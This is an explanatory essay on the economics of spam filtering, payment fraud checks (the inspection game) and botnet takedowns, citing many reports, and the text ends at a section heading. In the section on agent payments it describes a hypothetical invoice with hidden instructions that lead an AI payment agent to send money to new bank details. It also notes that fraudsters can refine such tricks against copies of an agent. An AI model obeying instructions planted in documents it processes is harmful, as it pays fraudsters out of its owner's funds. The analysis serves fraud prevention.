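Spammers also send messages through trusted companies. Kaspersky describes scammers who create a survey in Google Forms, put the scam in its description and fill it in using the victim's email address. Google then sends the victim a genuine notification containing the scam. Others registered on OpenAI's platform, entered a fraudulent link as the name of their organization and invited victims to join it. These emails pass authentication because Google and OpenAI did send them. Similarly, verifying that an AI agent belongs to a reputable company would not stop this kind of scam if strangers could get the agent to pass on their messages.

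Authentication is still useful, mainly because it lets a provider link past behaviour to a domain and block domains with bad records. Blocking is less effective when spammers can replace blocked domains cheaply.

### Half of spam is now AI-written

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025 language models were writing 51% of spam, but only 14% of business email compromise messages, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee for a payment. The security company worked with researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, who trained detectors on malicious and unwanted emails. They assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used those emails to measure how often the detectors wrongly flagged human writing.

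Spam doesn't seem to have increased as a result. The AI-written share of spam rose from almost zero to half in under two and a half years, yet spam's share of email was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2024. This evidence is only suggestive, since spam's share could stay flat while spam and legitimate email both grew. Barracuda's sample also contains only emails that it detected, so it would miss AI-written spam good enough to evade detection.

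The break-even condition plausibly explains the small effect. Writing was never a large part of the cost of bulk spam, because a spammer can write one message and send it to millions of people. Barracuda found that attackers used AI to polish their English and produce variants of the same message, and that the AI-written emails conveyed no more urgency than human ones. Rewording every message separately with a language model costs an estimated 0.17 cents per message, or $1,700 per million. That is over 400 times what the Storm campaign could have afforded, although a spammer could cut the cost by sending each version to many people. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, does not consider AI-written spam a cause for worry as long as it remains text.

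AI matters more in spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular person, because a human used to have to research and write to each victim. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a language model looked up 7,700 participants online and emailed each of them. The personalized emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, whether a person or a model had written the generic ones, so the advantage came from the personal details rather than better prose. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) found that fully automated emails and those written by human experts both had a 54% click rate, and estimated that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

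If those estimates are right, attacks that were once profitable only against executives could become profitable against ordinary employees. The number of attacks may already be rising. Kaspersky blocked 15% more malicious attachments in 2025 than in 2024. *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the industry coalition Anti-Phishing Working Group, reports in its headline an increase in scams by phone, email and social media. Neither finding shows that AI caused the increase.

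### Is spam solved?

Spam is nearly solved for Gmail users who only want to avoid advertisements for pills. Phishing remains a problem because a single message that gets through can empty a bank account, and the senders keep adapting. Among the invoice scams that Park and colleagues studied, the share asking victims to make contact offline, mostly by phone, rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. A phone number gives a filter less to inspect than a link to a fake website, and the rest of the fraud happens in a conversation outside email, which the filter can't inspect.

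Filtering also delays or discards some legitimate mail. Google says Gmail holds back fewer than 0.05% of messages for closer checks, and a short delay rarely matters. Wrongly discarding a message, such as a job offer, is worse, and these errors are hard to count because the recipient usually never learns that the message existed. Since users can report the spam they see, providers probably hear more about spam they let through than about real mail they block, which gives them a reason to filter too aggressively.

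The largest long-term harm from spam may be the concentration of email among a few providers. Reiley and Rao argue that economies of scale in spam prevention helped to cause it. A provider with billions of messages to learn from can recognize a new spam campaign sooner than a small provider can, so its users see less spam, and more people join. Senders must then follow the large providers' rules, which largely determine whether an email arrives. A company with an email department can meet Gmail's requirements easily, but a small club that runs its own mailing list may have its newsletter rejected.

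## Payment fraud and the cost of checking

Large email providers check every message because software does it almost for free. Checking a seller or an invoice usually costs more, because someone has to look up a company, phone a supplier or delay a genuine sale. People therefore check only some trades, and they check more when they expect more fraud. Game theorists call this contest between checkers and cheats an inspection game. Some fraud remains at equilibrium, even if every cheat would quit as soon as fraud stopped being profitable.

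### The inspection game

Suppose a buyer can check a trade for 0.50, and a check always exposes a cheat in time to prevent the loss. A buyer who skips the check and meets a cheat loses 100. The cheat gains 50 if the buyer doesn't check and pays a penalty of 450 if the buyer does. Compared with an honest trade that nobody checks, the two sides earn:

| | Seller is honest | Seller cheats |
|---|---|---|
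| Buyer checks | buyer −0.50, seller 0 | buyer −0.50, seller −450 |
| Buyer doesn't check | buyer 0, seller 0 | buyer −100, seller +50 |

If q is the share of trades that are fraudulent, a check saves the buyer 100q on average. A check costs 0.50, so it is worthwhile only when q is above 0.5%. If p is the share of trades that buyers check, a cheat earns an average of 50(1 − p) − 450p = 50 − 500p. Cheating is therefore profitable only when buyers check less than 10% of trades.

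In the mixed equilibrium, the only outcome in which nobody can gain by changing strategy, buyers check 10% of trades and 0.5% of trades are fraudulent. If buyers always checked, nobody would cheat and the checks would waste money. If they never checked, every seller would gain by cheating.

Now raise the penalty from 450 to 4,950. A cheat earns 50 − 5,000p, so buyers need to check only 1% of trades to make cheating unprofitable. But the buyer's side of the calculation is the same as before, so fraud stays at 0.5%. In general,

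share of fraudulent trades = cost of a check / loss from an unchecked fraud.

Neither the penalty nor the cheat's gain appears in this formula. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew the same conclusion about crime in *Penalty has no impact on crime* (1990).

Fraud and checking together cost buyers an average of 0.50 per trade whether the penalty is 450 or 4,950. With the lower penalty, buyers spend 0.05 on checks and lose 0.45 to fraud. With the higher penalty, they spend 0.005 and lose 0.495, because they check less and slightly more frauds succeed.

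The result depends on who receives the penalty. If a buyer who catches a cheat keeps a tenth of it, each fraud caught is worth 145 to the buyer under the lower penalty and 595 under the higher one. The resting level of fraud then falls from 0.34% to 0.08% as the penalty rises. But such a bounty also rewards buyers for accusing honest sellers.

If buyers and sellers adjust gradually by copying whoever earns more, fraud and checking move in cycles. Fraud rises, buyers check more, fraud falls, and buyers check less. Under replicator dynamics these cycles never die out, so 0.5% is a long-run average and not a stable mixture like the one in the yeast experiments. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) also applies evolutionary game theory, and argues that the paradox about penalties is resolved in finite populations.

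### Why honest people stop looking

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) described a related mechanism that needs no penalty. He asked whether a self-interested person would want a conscience. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but people known to blush have an advantage wherever business requires trust. Cheats gain by passing for honest people, and telling the two apart takes effort. Honest people make that effort while cheats are common and stop once cheats are rare, so cheats never quite disappear.

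In an invented example, two honest partners earn 3 each. A cheat earns 4 from an honest partner, who gets nothing, and two cheats get nothing from each other. An honest person can pay 0.30 to check potential partners and deal only with honest ones, which leaves 2.70. An honest person who trusts everybody earns 3(1 − x) on average, where x is the share of cheats. Checking and trusting earn the same when x is 10%.

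When cheats make up less than 10% of the population, honest people don't bother to scrutinise anyone, so cheats outearn them and spread. Above 10%, honest people scrutinise everyone, and cheats can deal only with each other. The share of cheats therefore settles at about 10%, as in the first invented market, but this model doesn't need the implausible assumption that exploiters do each other terrible harm. It does need a sign of honesty that is hard to fake, such as blushing. AI agents don't blush, but a verified identity might partly serve the same purpose.

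Other economists have argued that society should tolerate some fraud. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), Gary Becker proposed choosing the level of enforcement that minimises the harm from crime plus the cost of catching and punishing offenders. That level usually leaves some crime, because preventing the last few offences would cost more than the harm they do. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, applied similar reasoning to services such as car repair, where customers often can't tell whether they needed the work they paid for.

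The equilibrium amount of fraud can differ from the optimal amount. In the inspection game, fraud settles at 0.5% because no individual buyer gains by checking more, but buyers could do much better if they acted together.

### An inspector who can commit

The main objection to the inspection game is that its buyers decide separately for each trade whether to check it. Suppose an inspector instead commits in advance to checking a random 11% of trades, however little fraud there is. A cheat then loses 5 per attempt on average, so every rational cheat gives up and fraud falls to zero. The checks cost 0.055 per trade, about a ninth of the 0.50 that buyers lose in the mixed equilibrium.

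A harsher penalty also makes deterrence ten times cheaper for an inspector who can commit to a checking rate, although it can't lower fraud when buyers decide case by case whether to check. With a penalty of 4,950, checking 1.1% of trades is enough to deter fraud, at a cost of 0.0055 per trade.

The hard part is to keep checking once fraud is at zero. Every check then costs 0.50 and finds nothing, so an inspector who quietly stops will save money until the cheats notice. Game theorists call a player who can make a binding first move a Stackelberg leader. *Optimal Dynamic Inspection* (Solan and Zhao, 2017) analyses such a leader, who can inspect at most one of two agents in each period. This limit doesn't matter if a 10% chance of inspection deters each agent, but if each needs a chance above 50%, the inspector can't deter both at once.

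An inspector can use limited capacity more effectively by taking past records into account. *Experimental study of Compliance and leverage* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) discusses models in which an agency adjusts how often it inspects a firm based on the firm's past behaviour. In Harrington's version, a firm may obey a rule even when obeying costs more than the expected penalty in that period, because a good record affects how the agency treats it later. This approach helps where politics or law keeps fines low.

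Card networks and large trading platforms are well placed to commit to checking a set share of trades, because they handle millions of them, can build random checks into their software and can bind merchants by contract. Scattered buyers can't do this, because a buyer who makes one trade in a million has almost no influence on how cheats behave. That buyer would pay the full cost of each check while everyone else benefited from the deterrence. Shopping agents might be an intermediate case, because a developer could program every copy of an agent to check the same share of trades.

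One serious problem that remains even with commitment is false alarms. If a check wrongly condemns 1% of the honest sellers it examines, then checking 11% of trades with a penalty of 450 costs honest sellers an average of about 0.50 per trade, as much as buyers were losing before. The harsher penalty doesn't help, because there are fewer wrongful penalties but each is eleven times larger.

Some frauds are also hard to detect. If a check catches a fraud only half the time, the inspector has to check more than 20% of trades to deter cheats. If it catches a fraud less than 10% of the time, even checking every trade isn't enough.

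Penalties don't deter some cheats. A seller who can disappear before paying the penalty risks only a wasted attempt, so cheating is profitable unless the inspector checks every trade. Penalizing a hijacked agent doesn't deter the attacker who controls it. Checks can still block individual frauds of both kinds, but they don't discourage further attempts.

### How common payment fraud is

Payments are a good place to compare these ideas with data, because banks have to count fraud. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) puts fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) at €4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments. That rate had been roughly stable since 2022, although the amount stolen rose by 17% in 2024.

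| Payment type, 2024 | Fraud as a share of value | Share of fraud losses that customers bore |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 0.033% | 38% |
| E-money | 0.018% | 26% |
| Cash withdrawals | 0.010% | 53% |
| Credit transfers | 0.001% | about 85% |
| Direct debits | 0.001% | 53% |

Transfers have a much lower fraud rate than cards, but more money was stolen through them (€2.5 billion compared with €1.3 billion) because people move far more money by transfer. SigmaLive's *Payment fraud losses surge 16% in Cyprus to €3.7m* reports that fraud in the euro area alone kept growing, rising 8% to €1.9 billion in the second half of 2025, while the number of cases barely changed.

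UK card fraud has fallen relative to spending. Criminals took 5.7p of every £100 spent on UK cards in 2025, compared with 8.4p in 2016, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). UK Finance represents the banks and other financial firms that supply the data.

In the European data, fraud makes up about 0.015% of card payments and 0.002% of transfers by number, far below the 0.5% in the worked example. The average fraudulent payment is €76 by card and €2,155 by transfer. These fraud rates would be the game's resting points if a check cost about one cent for a card payment and four cents for a transfer. Such costs are plausible for automated checks, but that's weak evidence for the formula, because for any fraud rate there is a checking cost that fits, just as there are payoffs that fit any rate in Colman and Wilson's model.

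A better test is whether fraud moves towards payments too small to be worth checking carefully, and in the UK it has. The average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. The number of cases roughly doubled between 2016 and 2025, while total losses fell slightly, from £618.1 million to £594.9 million. UK Finance attributes the smaller losses to one-time passcodes and other authentication, which criminals can get around, but with more difficulty.

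The game is less realistic about how banks check. If buyers check a random 10% of trades, 90% of frauds succeed. In 2025, British banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment. Banks can do this because software screens payments cheaply and picks out suspicious ones for a more expensive check, such as a phone call. The remaining fraud consists of payments that the software classes as normal.

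### What chips and passcodes achieved

Chip cards nearly eliminated counterfeit card fraud, the kind they were designed to stop. A criminal can copy the data on a magnetic stripe onto a fake card, but a chip is much harder to copy. Counterfeit fraud on UK cards has fallen since 2008, according to UK Finance, and losses fell by a further 87% between 2016 and 2025, from £36.9 million to £4.7 million. Criminals mostly use the remaining counterfeits in countries that have not adopted chips.

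A criminal who can't copy a card can still use its number online. Fraud by internet, phone or mail order now makes up 71% of UK card fraud, at £423.5 million. In the European data, fraud accounts for 0.091% of the value of remote card payments and 0.007% of the value of in-person ones. Displacement is the movement of exploitation to another target or method when one is closed. Here it seems to have been only partial. Losses from remote card fraud in the UK were slightly lower in 2025 than in 2016, and card fraud as a whole fell by about a third relative to spending.

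European law addressed remote fraud with strong customer authentication, which requires at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. In 2024, card payments within the European Economic Area that skipped this step had twice the fraud rate of those that used it. Card fraud was also about 17 times more common than in domestic payments when the recipient's bank was outside the area, where the requirement may not apply.

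Payments that skip authentication differ from those that use it, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of authentication. Among transfers, authenticated payments have more fraud, and the EBA and ECB think this is probably because banks apply authentication to larger and riskier transfers. The exempt card payments include many small contactless purchases with very little fraud, so authentication may reduce card fraud by more than the twofold difference observed.

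Exemptions also give criminals a target. Banks may skip authentication for small remote card payments, and in the second half of 2024 those payments had a fraud rate of about 0.11%, higher than the rate for remote card payments in general. The inspection game also predicts this, because when a check could save less money, fraud has to be more common before people will pay for the check.

### Scams that victims authorise

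Authentication proves that the right person is making a payment, so it doesn't help when a criminal persuades that person to pay. Such cases rose from 65% of the value of fraudulent transfers in the European Economic Area in 2023 to 74% in 2024, or from roughly €1.3 billion to €1.9 billion, while other transfer fraud fell slightly. The EBA (2025) concluded that authentication remains effective against the frauds that dominated when the rules came in, but that manipulation of payers requires new measures.

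British figures show a similar shift. Between 2020 and 2025, unauthorised fraud fell from £783.8 million to £703.4 million, while authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim makes the transfer, rose from £420.7 million to £576.4 million. These totals don't prove that the same criminals changed methods. The increase is about twice the decrease, so some of it is probably new fraud that better authentication did not cause.

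The mix of authorised scams has changed too. In some, a criminal diverts a payment meant for somebody else, for example by sending a house buyer false bank details for their solicitor. Banks can often catch these by checking whether the name matches the account, and such scams fell from over half of authorised losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. In others, victims pay the person they intended to pay, but for an investment or product that doesn't exist, so a name check doesn't catch these scams. Losses from this second group, which also includes romance scams, rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million.

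That increase may overstate how quickly criminals are adapting. UK Finance counts a scam when a bank confirms it, but victims of investment or romance scams can take years to realise what has happened, so many of the losses counted in 2025 come from scams that began earlier.

### Making banks pay

The inspection game implies that fraud depends partly on who loses money from it. European customers bear about 85% of fraud losses on transfers. Suppose, then, that a bank bears 15 of the 100 lost in each fraud, and its employee can check a payment for 0.50. Checking is worthwhile for the bank only when more than 3.3% of such payments are fraudulent. If the bank had to refund 88 of the 100, it would check whenever fraud exceeded about 0.6%.

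Since October 2024, the UK has required banks and payment firms to reimburse victims of authorised scams, up to £85,000. It was still the only country to do so in June 2026, according to Phoebe Seers of Reuters. The sending and receiving firms share the cost, so the firm that holds the scammer's account has a reason to check its own customers more closely. In the first year, firms reimbursed 88% of the losses that the rules covered. Across all authorised fraud in 2025, including payments outside the rules, victims got back about 61% of their losses.

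It's less clear whether the rules reduced fraud. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes an independent evaluation by Frontier Economics, which found that the rules brought net benefits in their first year. Yet UK Finance reported a 19% rise in authorised fraud for 2025. In a statement on the evaluation, UK Finance objected that data based on when victims paid are incomplete. Such data would miss recent scams that victims have yet to notice, which makes the latest period look better than it was. UK Finance's own figures have the opposite problem, since they include scams from before the rules began.

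The two sets of figures also differ in coverage, because UK Finance counts international payments and transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the reimbursement rules leave out. The consumer group Which? points to a sharp increase in these two categories. If scammers are steering victims towards payments that no bank has to refund, the rules could be reducing fraud where they apply and moving some of it elsewhere, and both sets of figures could be broadly right.

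Reimbursement also gives customers less reason to check payments. A customer who expects to get back 88 of every 100 lost has little reason to spend 0.50 on a check until fraud exceeds about 4%. The rules are meant to limit this effect by excluding customers who were grossly negligent, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. Fraud will fall overall only if banks add more useful checks than customers drop. Banks probably do, since they see many accounts and a victim usually hears only the scammer's story.

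Sometimes someone other than the bank or the customer can check for fraud at the lowest cost. About 66% of authorised scam cases start online, and the websites where they start don't have to reimburse anyone. When UK Finance shared intelligence with one major platform in a trial, detection of fraudulent adverts rose by 30%. UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to share the cost of fraud. It represents banks, so it has an interest in this, but its argument is sound because platforms earn money from the fraudulent adverts they show.

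### When an AI agent pays a fraudster

All these rules assume that a person decides to pay. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary by Arzu Abbasova for the British security think tank RUSI, describes what could happen when an agent decides instead. A small business lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent follows them. The owner never clicked a malicious link or approved the payment.

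The case is hypothetical, but related problems have already appeared. After the British shoe brand Russell & Bromley closed its website in 2026, fraudsters set up copies of the site, and ChatGPT included some of these copies in its answers to shoppers. An agent with permission to buy could have paid the fraudsters.

Under British law, the invoice victim could seek a refund in two ways, but neither clearly applies. Banks must refund payments that the customer didn't authorise, but a customer can consent in advance. This owner allowed the agent to pay invoices, so the bank can argue that the payment was authorised. The reimbursement rules for authorised scams cover small businesses, but they define a scam as one where the fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer". They don't specify what happens when the fraudster deceives software.

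An owner who only let the agent pay existing suppliers, at bank details the business had already verified, has a stronger case that the payment to the fraudster was unauthorised than one who let the agent choose whom to pay. But the bank may not know which permission the owner gave. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

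In September 2026, six banks, including Bank of America and Capital One, published principles for shopping by AI agents. The principles call for an auditable record of each purchase that includes the customer's request, the authority the customer gave the agent, and what happened before and after payment (PYMNTS, *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome*, 2026). The banks were also worried that agents could expose card details and spread faster than consumer protections (Eric Revell, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, 2026).

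Pizzolato (2026) writes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that payment companies were not waiting for the banks. Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard had already released tools for managing the risks of agents. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* system keeps transaction details that the parties can verify in a dispute, while sharing as little other information as possible.

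Good records would settle many disputes about agents that exceed their instructions. If a customer asked for one television and the agent bought ten, the record would show it. Records would help less in the case of the deceived invoice agent. Its owner asked it to pay invoices and gave it authority up to £1,000, and the invoice it paid was for less than that. Everybody could agree on those facts and still disagree about who should bear the loss.

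The inspection game suggests assigning the loss to whoever can prevent it most cheaply, but when an agent makes the payment, several parties can each prevent part of it. The owner can restrict the agent to known suppliers. The bank can check that the payee's name matches the account. The developer can make the agent better at ignoring hidden instructions, and is the only one who can do so for every customer at once. If customers bear all the losses, developers will have less reason to pay for that improvement. If banks bear them all, they may block many legitimate payments by agents.

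American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce* quotes Amex as "standing behind the agents". If that means absorbing losses when agents go wrong, Amex will have a strong reason to check them, and as a card network it can commit to doing so. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has instead told customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer", according to RUSI.

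Agents could lower fraud by making checks cheaper. If an agent could check a seller for 0.01 instead of 0.50, the resting level of fraud in the worked example would fall from 0.5% to 0.01%. But the example assumes that a check always catches fraud. A fraudster can obtain the same agent and try tricks on it in private until one succeeds. That trick may then work on every other copy, and repeating the check would not help.

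PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents are unfair. Until the rules are clearer, a British business that lets an agent choose whom to pay can't count on a refund if somebody deceives the agent.

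## Botnets and what takedowns achieve

Penalties don't deter whoever controls a hijacked agent, so a market has to find and remove such agents. Botnets, the networks of hijacked computers behind much of the spam described earlier, provide a long record of what removal achieves.

Criminals who run botnets use them for their own schemes or rent them out. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* describes a botnet whose operators let other criminals install ransomware and banking malware through it. Other botnets carry out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, sending so much traffic to a website that it stops working.

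Owners rarely know that their machines are infected, and they have little reason to clean them because most of the harm falls on strangers. Malware authors try to keep owners unaware and largely unharmed. Srizbi, the malware behind the largest spam botnet of 2008, stopped sending whenever the user touched the mouse or keyboard. Stern presumes in *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer* (2009) that this was to avoid noticeably slowing the user's connection.

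### The infection threshold

The simplest model of computer infection comes from the study of disease. Every machine is either healthy or infected. Infected machines infect healthy ones at some rate, and owners clean infected machines at another. A cleaned machine can be infected again. Let R be the number of machines that one infected machine would infect before being cleaned, if all the others were healthy. The infection persists only if R is above 1.

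Suppose an infected machine infects another every ten days and its owner cleans it after 12 days on average. R is then 1.2, and the infection spreads. As it does, more of the machines it reaches already have it, and growth stops when

share of machines infected = 1 − 1/R,

which is about 17%. If owners cleaned their machines after nine days instead of 12, R would be 0.9 and the infection would die out. Under entry-removal balance, where bad agents arrive at a fixed rate, the same change would reduce their number by only a quarter. Here it does much more, because cleaning a machine early also spares the machines it would have infected.

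A one-day purge is far less effective. If the authorities clean 90% of the infected machines but owners still take 12 days to clean new infections, R stays at 1.2. The number of infected machines doubles every six weeks at first and returns to 90% of its old level after about nine months.

### How weak infections survive

The simple model fits real computer viruses badly. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Those that spread widely typically settled at a level where they infected a tiny fraction of all computers. The model produces this only if R is barely above 1 for virus after virus, which would be a strange coincidence. Strains also had characteristic lifetimes of 6 to 14 months, depending on their type, although antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks of the first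 report.

Their explanation is that some computers have vastly more connections than others. They simulated networks in which the average machine had six connections but a few had very many. If λ is the rate at which infection passes along one connection, divided by the rate of cleaning, the share of infected machines in these networks settles at approximately

2e^(−1/(3λ)).

At a spreading rate of λ = 0.1, an average machine infects at most 0.6 others before somebody cleans it. If every machine had six connections, the infection would die out, but in this network it settles at about 7% of machines. At half that rate, the share falls to 0.25%. It never reaches zero, however slowly the infection spreads. A machine with 1,000 connections can infect about 50 others even at the lower rate, and is soon reinfected after a clean-up.

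According to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, this result fails and the ordinary threshold returns when these highly connected machines are sufficiently rare. Protecting them also helps a great deal. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), a survey, cites a model of a growing network in which immunising 20% of the most connected machines prevents infection. The equivalent in an agent market would be to concentrate checks on the few agents or add-ons that most others use.

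Botnets don't follow the model exactly, because people control them. Srizbi's operators recruited machines through campaigns of deceptive emails, so infections rose when a campaign succeeded. Operators can also rebuild a botnet after a takedown, which a virus that spreads by itself can't do.

### McColo and the end of Srizbi

McColo, a hosting company in California, housed the control servers of botnets that sent more than 75% of the world's spam. On 11 November 2008, its internet providers disconnected it after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation. Stern, who worked for the email security company IronPort, saw spam fall immediately by two thirds. Spamhaus, which maintains lists of spam sources, saw it fall by about 60%.

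Other reports put the drop in spam anywhere from 5% to 90%, and Spamhaus attributes the low figures to counting spam after blocklists had already stopped some of it. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, found that spam caught by blocklists fell proportionately more than spam as a whole at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Much of the spam that disappeared was therefore easy to filter, and recipients probably noticed less improvement than the headline figures suggest.

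The McColo shutdown left the computers infected, and they started sending spam again within hours when McColo briefly regained a connection through another provider. Srizbi's operators needed two weeks to move their control servers to Estonia. Competitors filled part of the gap, and a researcher quoted in eWeek's *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown* thought that the owners of another botnet, Cutwail, had taken the opportunity to send more. By then, estimates in Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008) put spam at between just under half and two thirds of its old level.

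Stern dates the full recovery to early February 2009, when Srizbi again accounted for 60% of spam. *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reports Google figures that place it in the second half of March. The disconnection therefore reduced spam for three or four months.

Srizbi itself ended differently, after Microsoft began targeting it in February 2009 with the malware removal tool that it distributes with Windows updates. Within weeks, the tool had cleaned nearly all infected machines, and the operators don't seem to have tried to recover the rest. Stern, writing six weeks later, considered it too early to judge the long-term effect.

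It's unclear how much this clean-up reduced spam overall. In Stern's data, spam fell to the level of mid-2007, before Srizbi spread. But Google's data show spam back at its pre-McColo level in late March, after the clean-up, which suggests other botnets had taken over. Google's researchers also thought spammers were adapting by building sturdier botnets that sent less, or by running botnets below capacity to avoid attention.

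### Emotet's ten months of silence

The operation against Emotet in January 2021 combined all the main methods. Police from several countries took over its servers, and Ukrainian police arrested two people who ran its infrastructure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that investigators also placed their own file on the servers, which infected computers downloaded as a routine update. The file cut those computers off from the operators. *Keeping Up with the Emotets* (Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) reports that a later update removed Emotet from the machines.

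The Emotet botnet disappeared for nearly ten months, while other malware distributors, such as BazarLoader and IcedID, filled the gap. It returned in November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing it on computers. TrickBot had survived its own takedown in 2020, and Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues counted more than 140,000 TrickBot victims after that takedown. Shutting down one botnet may therefore achieve less if its business partners can still rebuild it.

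Emotet was smaller after it returned. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers over nine and a half months before the takedown. *Emotet Redux* (2022), by a large network company's research team, Black Lotus Labs, counted about 130,000 in nearly four months after the return. That is roughly a fifth as many per month, although the first count came from Emotet's own servers and the second from network traffic. The number of infected computers didn't rise much until January 2022, a year after the takedown.

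The security company ESET reports that Emotet fell silent again in April 2023. This time its operators had probably failed to find an effective new way to infect computers, according to WeLiveSecurity's *What's up with Emotet* (2023). If so, Emotet had fallen below the threshold, meaning it could no longer replace the machines it lost.

### Police action against attack services

The evidence for McColo and Emotet compares activity before and after each takedown, and other causes may have contributed to the changes. There is better evidence on booters, websites that sell DDoS attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, estimated how many attacks to expect each week from the long-term trend and the season, and looked for periods when the actual number was lower. *Assessing the Aftermath*, by Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), applied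 the same method to two later waves of seizures, shown in the last two rows below.

| Action | Date | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter section | October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| A court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS | December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators | April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
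| A court sentences a creator of the Mirai botnet, alongside other actions | October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests | December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 web addresses and arrest seven people | December 2022 | −20% to −40% | up to 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 web addresses | May 2023 | no clear change | – |

Collier and colleagues first found the dips in attacks and then matched them to events, so a chance match is more likely than if they had chosen the dates in advance. Vu and colleagues add that the number of attacks often drops around Christmas anyway, so the takedown may explain only part of the drop in December 2022.

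In that operation, police seized the 48 largest booters they could, about half of all those operating. Twenty-five returned, usually within a day, but their new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visits. The volume of attacks still recovered. Two major booters, which together accounted for over half of the attacks booters reported, survived both waves, and new small ones appeared. All 11 booters seized in the second wave came back. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first wave may have driven out the less committed operators, leaving those who were harder to deter.

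Enforcement can also provoke retaliation. After Dutch police led the seizure of Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%. After the seizures of December 2018, attacks of the usual type levelled off, but booters' own attack figures kept rising. Collier and colleagues believe the booters were switching to botnets.

The most encouraging result came from an advertising campaign that removed nobody. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets had risen throughout 2017 but stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew slightly faster than before. The United States serves as a control because its booter users share a language and online communities with British users but did not see the adverts. The campaign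 cost only a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets began to grow again soon after it ended, so the effect probably depended on reaching each new group of potential customers.

### The largest botnets of 2025 and 2026

In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities seized the infrastructure of four botnets called Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together they had hijacked more than three million devices, such as routers and webcams, according to Krebs on Security (2026), and two of them had set records for the size of their attacks. The figures for each botnet in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities Disrupt World's Largest IoT DDoS Botnets* (2026) add up to more than 316,000 attack commands, about two thirds of them from Aisuru.

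The seizures don't seem to have helped everywhere. CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026), published in June, found no improvement in DDoS attacks in Russia. The report covers only one country, and attacks there may have had other sources. In July, the FBI and Google took down NetNut, a proxy network that cybercriminals used. Poireault (2026), in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*, links NetNut and the Popa botnet to infections with variants of Mirai. Mirai's creators released its code in 2016, so anyone can build a new version even after they are convicted.

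Authorities disrupted the Sality botnet at the end of August 2026, after it had run since at least 2003. Its infected computers passed messages directly to one another, so it had no central server to seize, whereas Srizbi's operators had kept all their control servers in one building. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) credits this design for Sality's long survival. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) describes how the security company CrowdStrike eventually used the same design to cut off more than 15,000 computers from the botnet. Sality was tiny compared with Aisuru and similar botnets, so a botnet's size is a poor guide to how long it will last.

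### Why some removals last longer

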